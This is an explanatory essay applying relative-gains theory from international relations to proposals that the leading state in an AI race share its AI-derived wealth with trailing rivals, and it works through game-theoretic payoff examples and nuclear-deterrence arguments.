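# Relative-Gains Concerns Between States and the Sharing of AI Wealth

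## The proposal to pay the losers of an AI race

A relative-gains concern is a state's worry about how much a rival gains from a deal, in addition to its interest in its own gain. Suppose a trade agreement makes one country $10 billion richer, and its rival $30 billion richer, than they would be without it. The first country's absolute gain is $10 billion, and its relative gain, meaning its own gain minus its rival's, is minus $20 billion. Its government would sign if it cared only about the absolute gain, but might refuse if it expected the rival to spend the difference on missiles. Scholars of international relations spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing over which of these motives better describes real governments, mostly with trade and arms control in mind.

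Advanced AI raises the same problem with higher stakes. Some researchers fear that the United States and China will neglect safety as they race to build the most capable systems. One suggested remedy is for the leading country to promise, before anyone has won, to share the resulting wealth. Coming second would then be bearable, so neither country would need to take wild risks to avoid it. But the country in second place could end up richer and still be at the winner's mercy.

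### Why losing looks intolerable

The feared race is first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and then to superintelligence, which would be far more capable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers: the rival may get there first, the contest may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Haste increases the last danger because building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A government that is afraid of losing therefore has a reason to skimp on safety even if it understands the risk. Rendall and colleagues quote a strategy paper, co-written by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, that draws a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that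 officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

It is less clear that both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues point out that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if it were determined to win. They think talk of a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to join.

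*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the first formal account of how fear of losing reduces safety. In its model, n teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

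When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, every team settles on a safety level of s = μ/(en), or on full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% at full enmity (e = 1), a third at e = 0.75, and zero at e = 0.5. Cutting safety by a given amount always adds the same chance of winning, but winning matters less when losing is not so bad. Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity also reduces the risk under their other assumptions about information. Paying the loser is an attempt to lower e.

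There is little evidence from human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. A "Safe" move advanced a player by 1 step and an "Unsafe" move by 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that the cap and the players' general appetite for risk would affect these choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. Only the second pattern bears on payouts. It fits the theory but does little to confirm it, and it is the weaker of the two patterns. The researchers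 looked for it after their main predictions had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113).

### The prisoner's dilemma, and what a payment does to it

Two careful countries would both be better off than two reckless ones, but two obstacles keep them from simply agreeing to be careful. One is anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of any authority above states that can enforce their promises. The other is a pattern of incentives that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who are interrogated separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept quiet than if both betrayed each other.

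In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied this to two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, for the added risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance x of arriving first. For illustration, let A be 12, B be 4, c be 1 and x be 1/4. The table below gives the expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each cell.

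| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 9 by accelerating and 8 by holding back. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 5 by holding back. So Country 1 does better by accelerating in either case. The same is true of Country 2, and both end up with 7 when they could have had 8 by both holding back. The dilemma exists whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. It therefore depends heavily on the gap between first and second place, which a payment can shrink.

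Abraham and colleagues do not model such a payment, but it is easy to add one. If the winner gives the loser 3 units, first place is worth 9 and second place 7. Accelerating against a careful rival then brings 7.5, less than the 8 from mutual care, so a country no longer gains by doing it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too (7 against 6.5), so mistrust can still cause a race. The payment has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of roughly this kind from the start, because racing heightens the risks of great-power war and loss of control. If they are right, the two governments need reassurance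 more than payments.

The country that is behind is harder to keep in a mutual pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause. (Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.) A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. With winner-takes-all stakes (W = 1), fairly low uncertainty about the technology and a 15% chance that a racing winner causes a catastrophe, the paper's formula implies that two equal states will stick to a mutual pause if they think a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For a state so far behind that it has only a 12% chance of winning when both pause, the threshold is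 about 3.6, because it has little to lose by racing. Cutting W to 0.7 lowers that state's threshold considerably, to about 2.2, but this is still well above the threshold for equals.

All of these models combine everything bad about losing into a single number, which is a large part of why a payment works so smoothly in them. Roussel and colleagues state that W includes hostility, the spill-over benefits that reach the loser, and how quickly winning turns into military advantage. A payment adds to the spill-over benefits but has no obvious effect on the military advantage.

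### What the leader could share

Such a deal has to be made early. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares it to bargaining over the risk that lightning will strike a house, which is possible only before the strike. As long as the United States and China are both unsure who would win, each should prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. As the winner becomes easier to predict, the likely winner has less reason to sign.

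*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the fullest catalogue of what states could share, sorted by stage of production. A leading country could share development resources (computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods). States might, for example, pool computing power as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN. The leading country could also share access to finished systems through applications, paid interfaces or openly released models, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries. Or it could share financial proceeds, either from company profits or from tax revenue on AI. In their summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis mention a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute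 the dividends internationally.

Most of the GovAI report is about development and fairness, as is later work such as *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). But Dennis and colleagues also give a strategic reason for sharing, which is that it could make states less likely to race by "reducing the perceived costs of 'losing'". A state that believed it would receive the promised share might do better to cut its own AI investment and take that share than to enter a risky contest it would probably lose.

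Clare and colleagues warn that sharing, especially of technology, can narrow the gap between leader and follower, and a follower with a better chance of winning may join a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of. Money looks safer in this respect. Clare and colleagues note that it leaves recipients the most freedom in how to use it, but that it may not satisfy countries that want a part in developing AI.

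The GovAI report only briefly discusses payments to an actual competitor, as opposed to poorer or friendly countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer rivals restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect such programmes to face greater political and security difficulties than other forms of benefit-sharing. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) see benefit-sharing as increasingly a form of soft-power rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and worry that it will entrench the powers that do the sharing. A rival government could easily see an American offer the same way.

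### Wealth without control

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), an essay Michel Justen wrote during a fellowship in AI governance, draws the distinction that matters most for such a rival. "Benefit-sharing" leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, while "power-sharing" changes it. Monetary aid set at a percentage of AI profits is benefit-sharing, but unmonitored access to the best American models is power-sharing, because the receiver could put them to military use or build on them. Justen concedes that the line is blurry, since a very lucrative payment that the giver can never take back starts to look like power-sharing too.

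The leader is the state ahead in advanced AI, and a trailing state is one that is behind but could still compete. A payout is a transfer of AI-derived wealth from the leader to a trailing state, with no share in control of the technology. Control-sharing gives the trailing state capabilities or decision rights that change the balance of power. Justen doubts that payouts alone would be enough for the largest bargains. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep the technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping.

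Two schools of international relations theory give different reasons for expecting states to accept or reject such a deal. Neorealists argue that anarchy makes states guard their security and their position relative to others, so they expect a government to refuse some profitable deals because its rival would profit more. One neorealist, Joseph Grieco, wrote a formula that includes how much weight a state gives to the gap between its rival's gains and its own. Neoliberal institutionalists (the name has nothing to do with free-market economics here) argue that self-interested states can sustain cooperation under anarchy, helped by institutions such as treaties and inspection agencies. They reply that fear of a rival's larger gain blocks agreements only under certain conditions.

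An AI payout may well meet those conditions, because the leader could gain military dominance, a lead large enough to coerce or defeat a rival with little harm to itself. Nobody knows whether AI can provide such dominance. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could cancel an adversary's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by creating an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed the efforts.

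Suppose, though, that the lead is real and that the leader would keep paying, which is a large assumption. A trailing state must then decide whether to accept a deal that would make it wealthier than it expects to be without one, but would also make its rival militarily dominant.

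## The neorealist claim that a rival's larger gain can outweigh one's own

The neorealist case for refusing such a deal starts with Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded the school. Waltz imagined two states that could both profit by cooperating, but would split the profit two to one. The state with the larger share might spend its extra wealth on "a policy intended to damage or destroy the other". Waltz thought that insecure states therefore have to ask who will gain more, not just whether both will gain. Grieco (1988) quotes this passage in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, as part of his attack on the neoliberals.

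The problem can arise even when neither state is hostile. Waltz attributed it to each government's uncertainty about what the other will want later. Leaders die or lose elections, and their successors inherit whatever wealth and weapons an old agreement brought in.

According to *Reckless States and Realism*, by the realist John Mearsheimer, Waltz assumed that states are the main actors under anarchy and that their primary motive is to survive. From this, Waltz deduced that a state will try to be somewhat stronger than its potential rivals. But in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz described power as only a possibly useful means rather than an end in itself, and thought that states run risks with too much of it as well as with too little.

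Grieco also sees states as cautious. He calls them "defensive positionalists" because each watches its position relative to others, mainly to keep them from getting ahead. Oran Young had taken realism to mean that states want the highest possible rank, and Joanne Gowa had suggested that under realism a state might show "negative altruism" and value its lead over others for its own sake. Grieco answered that some states may be like this, but that all states fear that others will gain more and grow stronger.

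Mearsheimer's own theory, from *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), is that states try to gain as much power as they can. Scholars call this offensive realism, and Waltz's version defensive realism. Under defensive realism, a state trailing in AI might accept a bargain that kept it roughly level with the leader, and the leader might settle for a modest lead. If Mearsheimer is right, the leader has little reason to stop at a modest lead, and the trailing state will want dominance if it sees a chance of getting it.

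### Cheating, and the gap that remains without it

Grieco argued that neoliberals had dealt with only one of the two obstacles that anarchy creates for cooperation. They recognized that nobody can enforce promises between states, but overlooked that nobody will reliably rescue a state from attack either, so states have to look after their own survival.

If a leading state promises a trailing state a fifth of its AI wealth, the trailing state may suspect that the payments will stop once it has dropped out of the race. Inspectors, published accounts and penalties might all reduce this fear of cheating. But even if the leader paid in full every year for as long as anyone could foresee, it would still keep four times as much as it gave away, and could spend that on its armed forces. Confirming that the leader had paid what it owed would not reduce the trailing state's reason to worry about the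 other four fifths.

The two schools therefore expect different things from the same treaty. Neoliberals tend to think agreements work better when they are meant to last, and that linking several issues helps by adding to everybody's gains. Grieco thought the size of the gap mattered more than the length of the agreement. He also expected linking issues to do harm in some cases, such as when industrial gains also strengthen an army, because gains can then be unequal in more ways. An AI payout would have to last a long time, and it would tie money to military power more closely than most bargains do.

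Grieco saw economic relations among rich, mostly allied countries as the hardest test for realism, so he went on to study trade negotiations. He thought the corresponding test for neoliberals would be military dealings between East and West. A bargain between the United States and China over AI looks much more like the East–West case. Even Charles Lipson, one of the neoliberals Grieco criticised, expected states to be sensitive to relative gains in security relationships.

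Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi (2010), in *Which Synthesis?*, doubt that the fear of a rival's larger gain and the fear of cheating are two separate obstacles to a deal. A state that stands to gain too much can hand some of the gain back, as a side-payment or a concession on another issue. Even two states obsessed with relative gains could then reach a deal, as long as each trusted the other to deliver. On this view, the fear of a rival's larger gain blocks a deal only when states also fear cheating.

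Their test case is Austria and Prussia in the late 18th century, bitter rivals that kept a close count of each other's territory. In 1772 they joined Russia in annexing parts of Poland. They could divide the land finely enough that neither rival gained a significant advantage, and the three powers agreed on a date for occupying their shares, so none had to wait for its land. In the same decade Austria wanted Bavaria, and Prussia wanted Ansbach and Bayreuth. Each could have supported the other's claim, but both preferred to wait until the local rulers died without direct heirs, and nobody knew which ruler would die first. Whichever state gained its territory first could then have refused to support the other, and they never made the deal.

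Grieco accepts that compensation sometimes works. In his 1988 article, he mentions the special subsidies that helped bring Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer to fund most of a Nordic development bank, which made a proposed Nordic economic union more attractive to Norway. But he argues that such solutions are not always available, and do not always work when they are.

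An AI payout is compensation of this kind. Money is easy to divide, but military dominance is not, because two states cannot each be able to defeat the other easily. A payment could restore the balance only if the trailing state could use it to regain its security, in which case the leader would no longer be dominant. Otherwise, the trailing state still has something to fear from the leader, even if the leader pays in full and on time.

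### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the argument as a formula for how much a deal is worth to a state:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the sensitivity coefficient, the weight the state puts on the gap between them. Grieco compares k to a number in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races, which measures how strongly a state feels it must match a rival's new weapons. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, a dollar of its partner's lead bothers it as much as losing a dollar of its own gain.

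Suppose a deal would bring the trailing state $200 billion and the leader $800 billion, and neither would gain anything without it. The gap is $600 billion, so the deal is worth 200 − 600k to the trailing state, where k is the weight it gives each dollar of the gap. At k = 0.2 the deal is worth $80 billion, and the state accepts. At k = 1/3 it is worth nothing, and at any higher k the state refuses. A state that minded each dollar of the leader's advantage as much as losing 34 cents would therefore turn down $200 billion.

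More generally, the state accepts if V/W is greater than k/(1 + k). It must get more than a quarter of what its rival gets if k is 1/3, more than half if k is 1, and more than three quarters if k is 3.

The formula also applies to the leader, which benefits from the gap. A leader with the same k would value the deal at 800 + 600k, more than the money it receives. This fits poorly with the idea of a defensive state, which should be relieved not to be behind but should get no extra satisfaction from being far ahead. Each extra dollar the leader pays to its rival also narrows its lead by two dollars, so it counts as a loss of 1 + 2k dollars.

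Grieco thought that k is above zero between any two states, even allies, but that it varies widely. It is low in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of independent countries that are confident they will not fight each other. Deutsch's examples were the United States with Canada, and Norway with Sweden. As relations get closer to war, k rises. In a later book, *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco added other influences. A shared enemy lowers k, and so does a difference in power so large that no plausible deal could change it. k is higher for states in decline than for rising ones, and higher when a partner could easily turn its gains into military strength or bargaining power.

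Most of these factors suggest a high k between the United States and China. They are rivals of roughly comparable strength, and advanced AI has military uses. A shared enemy is the one factor that could lower k, if both governments came to see uncontrollable AI as a threat to them both.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, explains why a large difference in power should lower k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains. A much weaker state is reluctant to risk conflict with the stronger one, and the stronger one has little to fear from small additions to the weaker one's power. When two states are nearly level, each is likely to see any addition to the other's strength as a threat. Lieshout offers no data to support this reasoning. If it is right, sensitivity to relative gains would be greatest while the AI race is still close, which is awkward for a bargain because that is also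 when the leader has most reason to sign one.

The formula does not explain why a state should care about the gap, beyond a general fear of attack. Robert Powell, another political scientist, left k out and derived the fear from how little a rival would lose by using force.

### Where the formula and the words disagree

Lieshout accepts Grieco's basic assumptions about anarchy, but argues that Grieco's formula does not match his verbal rule. Under the verbal rule, a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its commitment if it believes that its partners are gaining more, even if its own gain is large. Taken literally, this means that any gap in the partners' favour is enough for at least a partial refusal.

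Lieshout tries the formula on a deal that brings one state 25 and its partner 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the first state should refuse. But if k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, and the state accepts. Grieco had introduced k to show why cooperation is difficult, but here it makes cooperation easier than his verbal rule allows. It also does so when the gap is small. If the partner gained 26, the first state would refuse only if k were above 25.

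Lieshout traces the first problem to values of k of 1 or less, but it arises at any finite k, because a state that follows the formula will accept some gap in its rival's favour. The formula approaches the verbal rule, under which the state insists on gaining at least as much as its partner, only as k grows without limit.

This objection applies more to Grieco's wording than to his theory. Elsewhere he allowed that a large absolute gain can outweigh a relative loss, which follows from his formula but contradicts his verbal rule. Lieshout's replacement is also more similar to Grieco's formula than it looks. It values a deal at λV + (1 − λ)(V − W), where λ is the weight of the state's own gain, between 0 and 1. Leaving aside Lieshout's allowances for probability and later gains, this is Grieco's formula divided by 1 + k, so a state should accept the same deals under both. A λ of 3/4 corresponds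 to a k of 1/3 and makes the payout of 200 and 800 worth zero, as before.

### What the trailing state would get without a deal

Lieshout's other objection is more serious. Grieco compares a state's gain with its partner's, but a government also has to compare the deal with what it expects to happen without one. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. Lieshout also mentions the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver may hate to lose, but losing is better than a crash. Conversely, a state should refuse a deal in which it gains more than its partner if it would be better off with no deal.

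The calculation for the payout assumed that neither state would gain anything without it. That is unlikely in an AI race, because the leader would presumably carry on. Suppose instead that, without the payout, the trailing state would gain 50 and the leader 900. The formula values this fallback at 50 − 850k for the trailing state. The payout is still worth 200 − 600k, which is better by 150 + 250k. This difference is positive however much the trailing state minds the gap, and it grows as k rises, so the trailing state should accept the payout.

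The payout narrows the gap between the two states from 850 to 600. Compared with the outcome in which the trailing state loses the race and gets no payout, the trailing state is 150 better off and the leader is 100 worse off. So if the trailing state asks, as Waltz does, who gains more, the answer is the trailing state itself. The deal leaves the leader militarily dominant, but that is a weak objection if the leader would be dominant anyway.

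The trailing state has a reason to refuse the payout once its fallback is better. Suppose the race would end without a decisive winner, leaving the trailing state with 150 and the leader with 250. The table below shows how much the payout and both fallbacks are worth to the trailing state at four levels of k.

| Outcome | Trailing state | Leader | Gap | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 1/3 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
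| Payout | 200 | 800 | 600 | 200 | 140 | 0 | −400 |
| No deal, clear defeat | 50 | 900 | 850 | 50 | −35 | −233 | −800 |
| No deal, no decisive winner | 150 | 250 | 100 | 150 | 140 | 117 | 50 |

The payout is better than a clear defeat in every column. Compared with a race that has no decisive winner, it makes the trailing state 50 richer but widens the gap by 500, so the state refuses if k is above 0.1. This threshold is much lower than the one third in the first calculation, even though the payout is the same size.

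A real government would not know which of these fallbacks it faced. If it were certain of a clear defeat, a concern for relative gains would give it no reason to turn down a payout it trusted. The neorealist argument leads to refusal only if the trailing state sees some prospect of doing better than losing. It might hope to win or to catch up before the leader could exploit its lead, or it might doubt that AI will bring anyone military dominance. How good the prospect has to be depends on the odds of each outcome and on k.

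In the example of a clear defeat, the leader would be 100 richer without the deal, so it too would sign only in return for something, such as a slower and safer race. A trailing state with no hope of winning can usually do less to provide this, although a reckless one could still cause a disaster. The leader therefore probably benefits most from restraint by states that still have a chance of winning, and those states have the most reason to refuse the deal.

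## How the cost of using force decides whether a rival's lead matters

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) explains why states that want only absolute gains can still fear a rival's lead. In Powell's model, states turn down profitable deals when a rival could use its larger gain to attack them later. Whether the rival would attack depends on how much it would lose by fighting.

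Powell objected that both schools started from an assumption about what states want and derived the behaviour they expected from it. As Miller (2025) complains in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, evidence cannot settle such a debate, because the two sides have assumed different kinds of state. Economists avoid this problem when they study firms. A monopolist usually charges more than a firm with many competitors, and economists attribute the difference to weaker constraints rather than greater greed, since they assume that both firms maximise profit. Powell likewise held states' preferences fixed and varied their circumstances.

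### Refusing a profitable deal without caring about rank

In Powell's model, two states first choose whether to cooperate, and this choice may leave one with more than the other. A state can later use force, and any earlier advantage helps it win. Before agreeing to cooperate, each state therefore has to work out what its rival would do afterwards. The example below uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Powell's mathematics, but it follows the same steps.

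Country A and Country B each expect an income of 100 in the second period. In the first period they can sign a trade deal that brings A 10 and B 30. If they fight in the second period, the winner takes both incomes, 200 in all, and each side pays a cost of c. Without the deal they are equally strong, so each would have a 50% chance of winning. If they sign, B spends its advantage on weapons, which raise its chance of winning to 60%.

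Without the deal, neither country attacks, because an even chance of winning 200 is worth 100, which each already has, and a war would also cost something. After the deal, B can expect 0.6 × 200 − c, or 120 − c, from attacking and 100 from staying at peace, so B attacks if c is below 20. The table shows what each country can expect over both periods.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, peace | 100 | 100 |
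| Deal, peace | 110 | 130 |
| Deal, B attacks, cheap war (c = 5) | 85 | 145 |
| Deal, B attacks, costly war (c = 40) | 50 | 110 |

If war costs little, B does better by attacking (145) than by keeping the peace (130). A foresees that signing would leave it with 85, while refusing would leave it with 100, so it refuses a deal that would have made it richer if B could have committed to peace. If war is costly, B would get 110 by attacking and 130 by keeping the peace, so it does not attack, and A signs and ends up with 110. A wants as much income as it can get in both cases, but an observer who saw only its decisions might think it cared about relative gains in the first case but not in the second.

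The threshold of 20 is the rise in B's chance of winning (10 percentage points) multiplied by the value of what the two sides would be fighting over (200). It would be lower if wealth were harder to turn into military strength. If B's advantage raised its chance of winning only to 52%, B would attack only if c were below 4, and A could safely sign even if c were 5. This is why a payment in money might worry a rival less than a transfer of technology with the same market value. But a large enough gap in money can also worry a rival, because a government can spend an economic surplus on weapons as well as on schools. A state may therefore prefer no trade to an extremely lopsided deal, as the teaching site Game Theory 101 explains in *The Relative Gains Problem*.

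In practice B would probably make threats before it fought. Once the deal has made B stronger, an equal division of income no longer matches what each country could win by force. Powell (1996) traces the risk of war to this mismatch. When it is small, an attacker would gain too little to cover the cost of fighting, but with c at 5 it is large enough for B to exploit. B would rather fight than accept less than 15 for keeping the peace, and A would pay up to 25 to avoid a war. If B asks for 15, A pays and there is no war. But A gained only 10 from the deal, so the payment leaves it 5 worse off than if it had made no deal.

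The cost of war therefore determines how sensitive A appears to be to B's gains. The next table assumes that B demands the smallest sum it would accept instead of war. The last column gives the k at which Grieco's formula, here 10 − 20k, yields the same value for the deal.

| Cost of war to each side | What B can demand | Value of the deal to A | Equivalent k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −10 | 1 |
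| 5 | 15 | −5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A low cost of using force can spoil even a deal with equal gains. Suppose A and B would each gain 20, but B could cheat and take 30, leaving A with 10. Normally A could respond by cutting off later trade, and if B would lose 15 as a result, it has no reason to cheat. But when c is 5, cheating also gives B the military edge it needs to extract 15 from A, which cancels the penalty. B ends up 10 better off than by cooperating, and A, expecting this, refuses the deal. Andreatta and Koenig-Archibugi argued that the fear of a rival's larger gain and the fear of cheating are one obstacle. The two are hard to separate in this example, because the lead B gains by cheating is what makes cheating so dangerous.

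The state that gains more can also have something to fear. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022), in *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, model two countries that divide their resources between consumption, future production and weapons, knowing that they may later fight. In their model, the poorer country tends to take advantage of the richer one's more prudent behaviour. For a similar reason, a leader in AI might worry that a poorer rival would spend its payout on arms.

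### The fear as an effect

In a later review of the debate, *Anarchy in international relations theory*, Powell (1994) disputed Grieco's insistence that a state's interests must include one term for its own gain and another for the gap. Powell replied that this may be true of a particular model but not of all models. At best, Grieco's formula is what economists call a reduced form, which summarizes the outcome of a process without describing the process itself. In the example of A and B, k is such a summary, and the underlying process is B's decision about whether to use force.

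As Miller reads the 1994 article, scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. A state's fear of a rival's gains depends on how secure the state is, so a theory should explain that fear rather than assume it. Miller similarly objects to explanations based on anarchy, which is always present and so cannot explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others. The cost of force, however, varies between pairs of countries and over time.

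The difference between the two accounts matters for an AI bargain. If k were a fixed trait of the Chinese or American government, researchers could estimate it from past trade disputes and apply the estimate to a payout. If k depends on the cost of force, a government that has tolerated unequal trade for decades might refuse an unequal payout once it expected AI to greatly reduce the cost of war for its rival. It might also accept an unequal payout from a country it deeply distrusts, as long as that country would still face ruin if it attacked.

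For this argument to work, the cost of force has to include more than military losses. Australia could probably defeat New Zealand without heavy losses, but New Zealand does not limit its trade with Australia for fear of invasion. The model can explain this only if the cost includes everything else an Australian government would lose by attacking, such as its allies, its trade and its next election, or if Australia would gain little from the conquest. Grieco would say that the two countries are confident they will never fight, so k is low. The two accounts differ here mainly in whether they count the same facts as costs and benefits of force or as part of k. They differ more when the cost of force changes but relations between the governments do not, which some people expect to happen because of AI.

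In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), James Fearon models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They value weapons for what weapons can win, protect or obtain in negotiations, and don't value being ahead for its own sake. Both would be better off with smaller armies, but they can limit their arms only to the point where one of them could profit from a sudden build-up followed by an attack. The danger of war therefore limits their cooperation and keeps them spending on arms in peacetime.

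Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions, contrary to most scholars' view that it makes relations between states worse. His result does not help a trailing state when only its rival has become better at attacking. In Powell's terms, the trouble comes when one side can use force at low cost and the other has just helped to fund it.

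### Dividing a fixed sum and enlarging it

The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner had a more basic objection, which Miller repeats with enthusiasm. Both start from bargaining, where two states have to divide something, such as territory or a dollar, and whatever one gets, the other does not. On this view, any good important enough to fight over is divisible, so all gains are relative, and it makes no sense to ask whether a state is pursuing relative or absolute gains.

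Miller's example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border. It reaffirmed the existing line, which China had largely imposed on India, so China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Relations were calmer afterward, which a neoliberal might call a gain for both countries. Miller calls this a dividend and says that it does not change how the two divided the disputed land.

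Wagner's description is convincing for a border, where the two countries cannot create more land by agreeing. It is less convincing for trade, or for a deal that makes an AI disaster less likely. In the example of A and B, the deal creates 40 units of additional income, so both countries can be better off than before. Only the later contest, over the 200 units of second-period income, fits Wagner's description. Both parts matter in Powell's model, because the first-period deal that benefits both countries also makes A lose the second-period contest.

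An AI payout has the same structure. If the leader's AI wealth is a fixed sum, each dollar it hands over leaves it with a dollar less, and the size of the payout is the kind of bargaining problem Wagner describes. But a bargain that slowed the race and reduced the risk of catastrophe would give both countries more to divide. In the calculation by Abraham and colleagues, mutual care produces this kind of gain.

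Scholars often show that cooperation is possible by having the same two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, so that each can punish the other for earlier betrayals. Miller also points out, more importantly for AI, that this assumes both players will still be there for the next round. If one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A trailing state that expects to be at the leader's mercy therefore cannot count on a later chance to punish the leader for a betrayal.

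### Whether a lead in AI would make force cheap

On Powell's account, a trailing state should fear a leader's wealth to the extent that it lets the leader use or threaten force without losing more than it gains. This condition is hard to meet when the target has nuclear weapons. Suppose that B would certainly win a conventional war and take A's whole income of 100, but that A's nuclear weapons, if enough of them survived the first attack, would do damage that B values at 1,000. Ignoring all other losses, B gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If the damage would be 10,000, the chance has to be below 1%. More tanks or drones would not help B, since it is already certain to win the conventional war and needs instead to be nearly certain that A cannot strike back.

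In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that AI could bring a state close to that. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper, among other works, for the fear that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the prospect is serious enough for states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that is about to win such a lead. Sabotage might give a trailing state a third option besides racing and accepting a payout, though Rendall and colleagues point to disagreement about whether cyberattacks could stop an AI programme.

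Fearon takes nearly the opposite view in an essay for the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks that nuclear weapons have broken the link between wealth and safety from invasion. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny compared with either of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now it has enough nuclear weapons to make an invasion disastrous, so it is quite secure. Fearon adds that America's enormous military superiority has given it no noticeable ability to make North Korea give up those weapons.

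He draws the same conclusion about AI wealth. Even massive economic growth would not give the leader a meaningful advantage in taking territory from a state that could still destroy some of the leader's cities. That would remove the step in Powell's model by which a gap in gains leads to an attack. A rival could then grow several times richer without giving the trailing state much more reason to fear conquest.

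To escape this situation, Fearon argues, a leader would need either a first strike that disarmed its rival or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps all going right at about the same time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. AI might suggest a better plan, but it could not reliably estimate the plan's chance of working. The target can also add decoys or move its forces at random, and no amount of intelligence can predict random movements without the relevant information. Missile defence has a further weakness because missiles are not the only way to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia has already worked on alternatives, apparently in part out of concern about American missile defences.

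Fearon acknowledges some exceptions. An AI that could control people's minds would defeat most of these precautions, but he does not think it likely. If AI let only one side find every intrusion into its own networks and disable the other's military communications, that side's conventional attacks could become much stronger, at least for a time, though he does not know whether this is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's systems, he thinks this might slightly favor peace, because neither would trust its own equipment enough to start a complicated operation.

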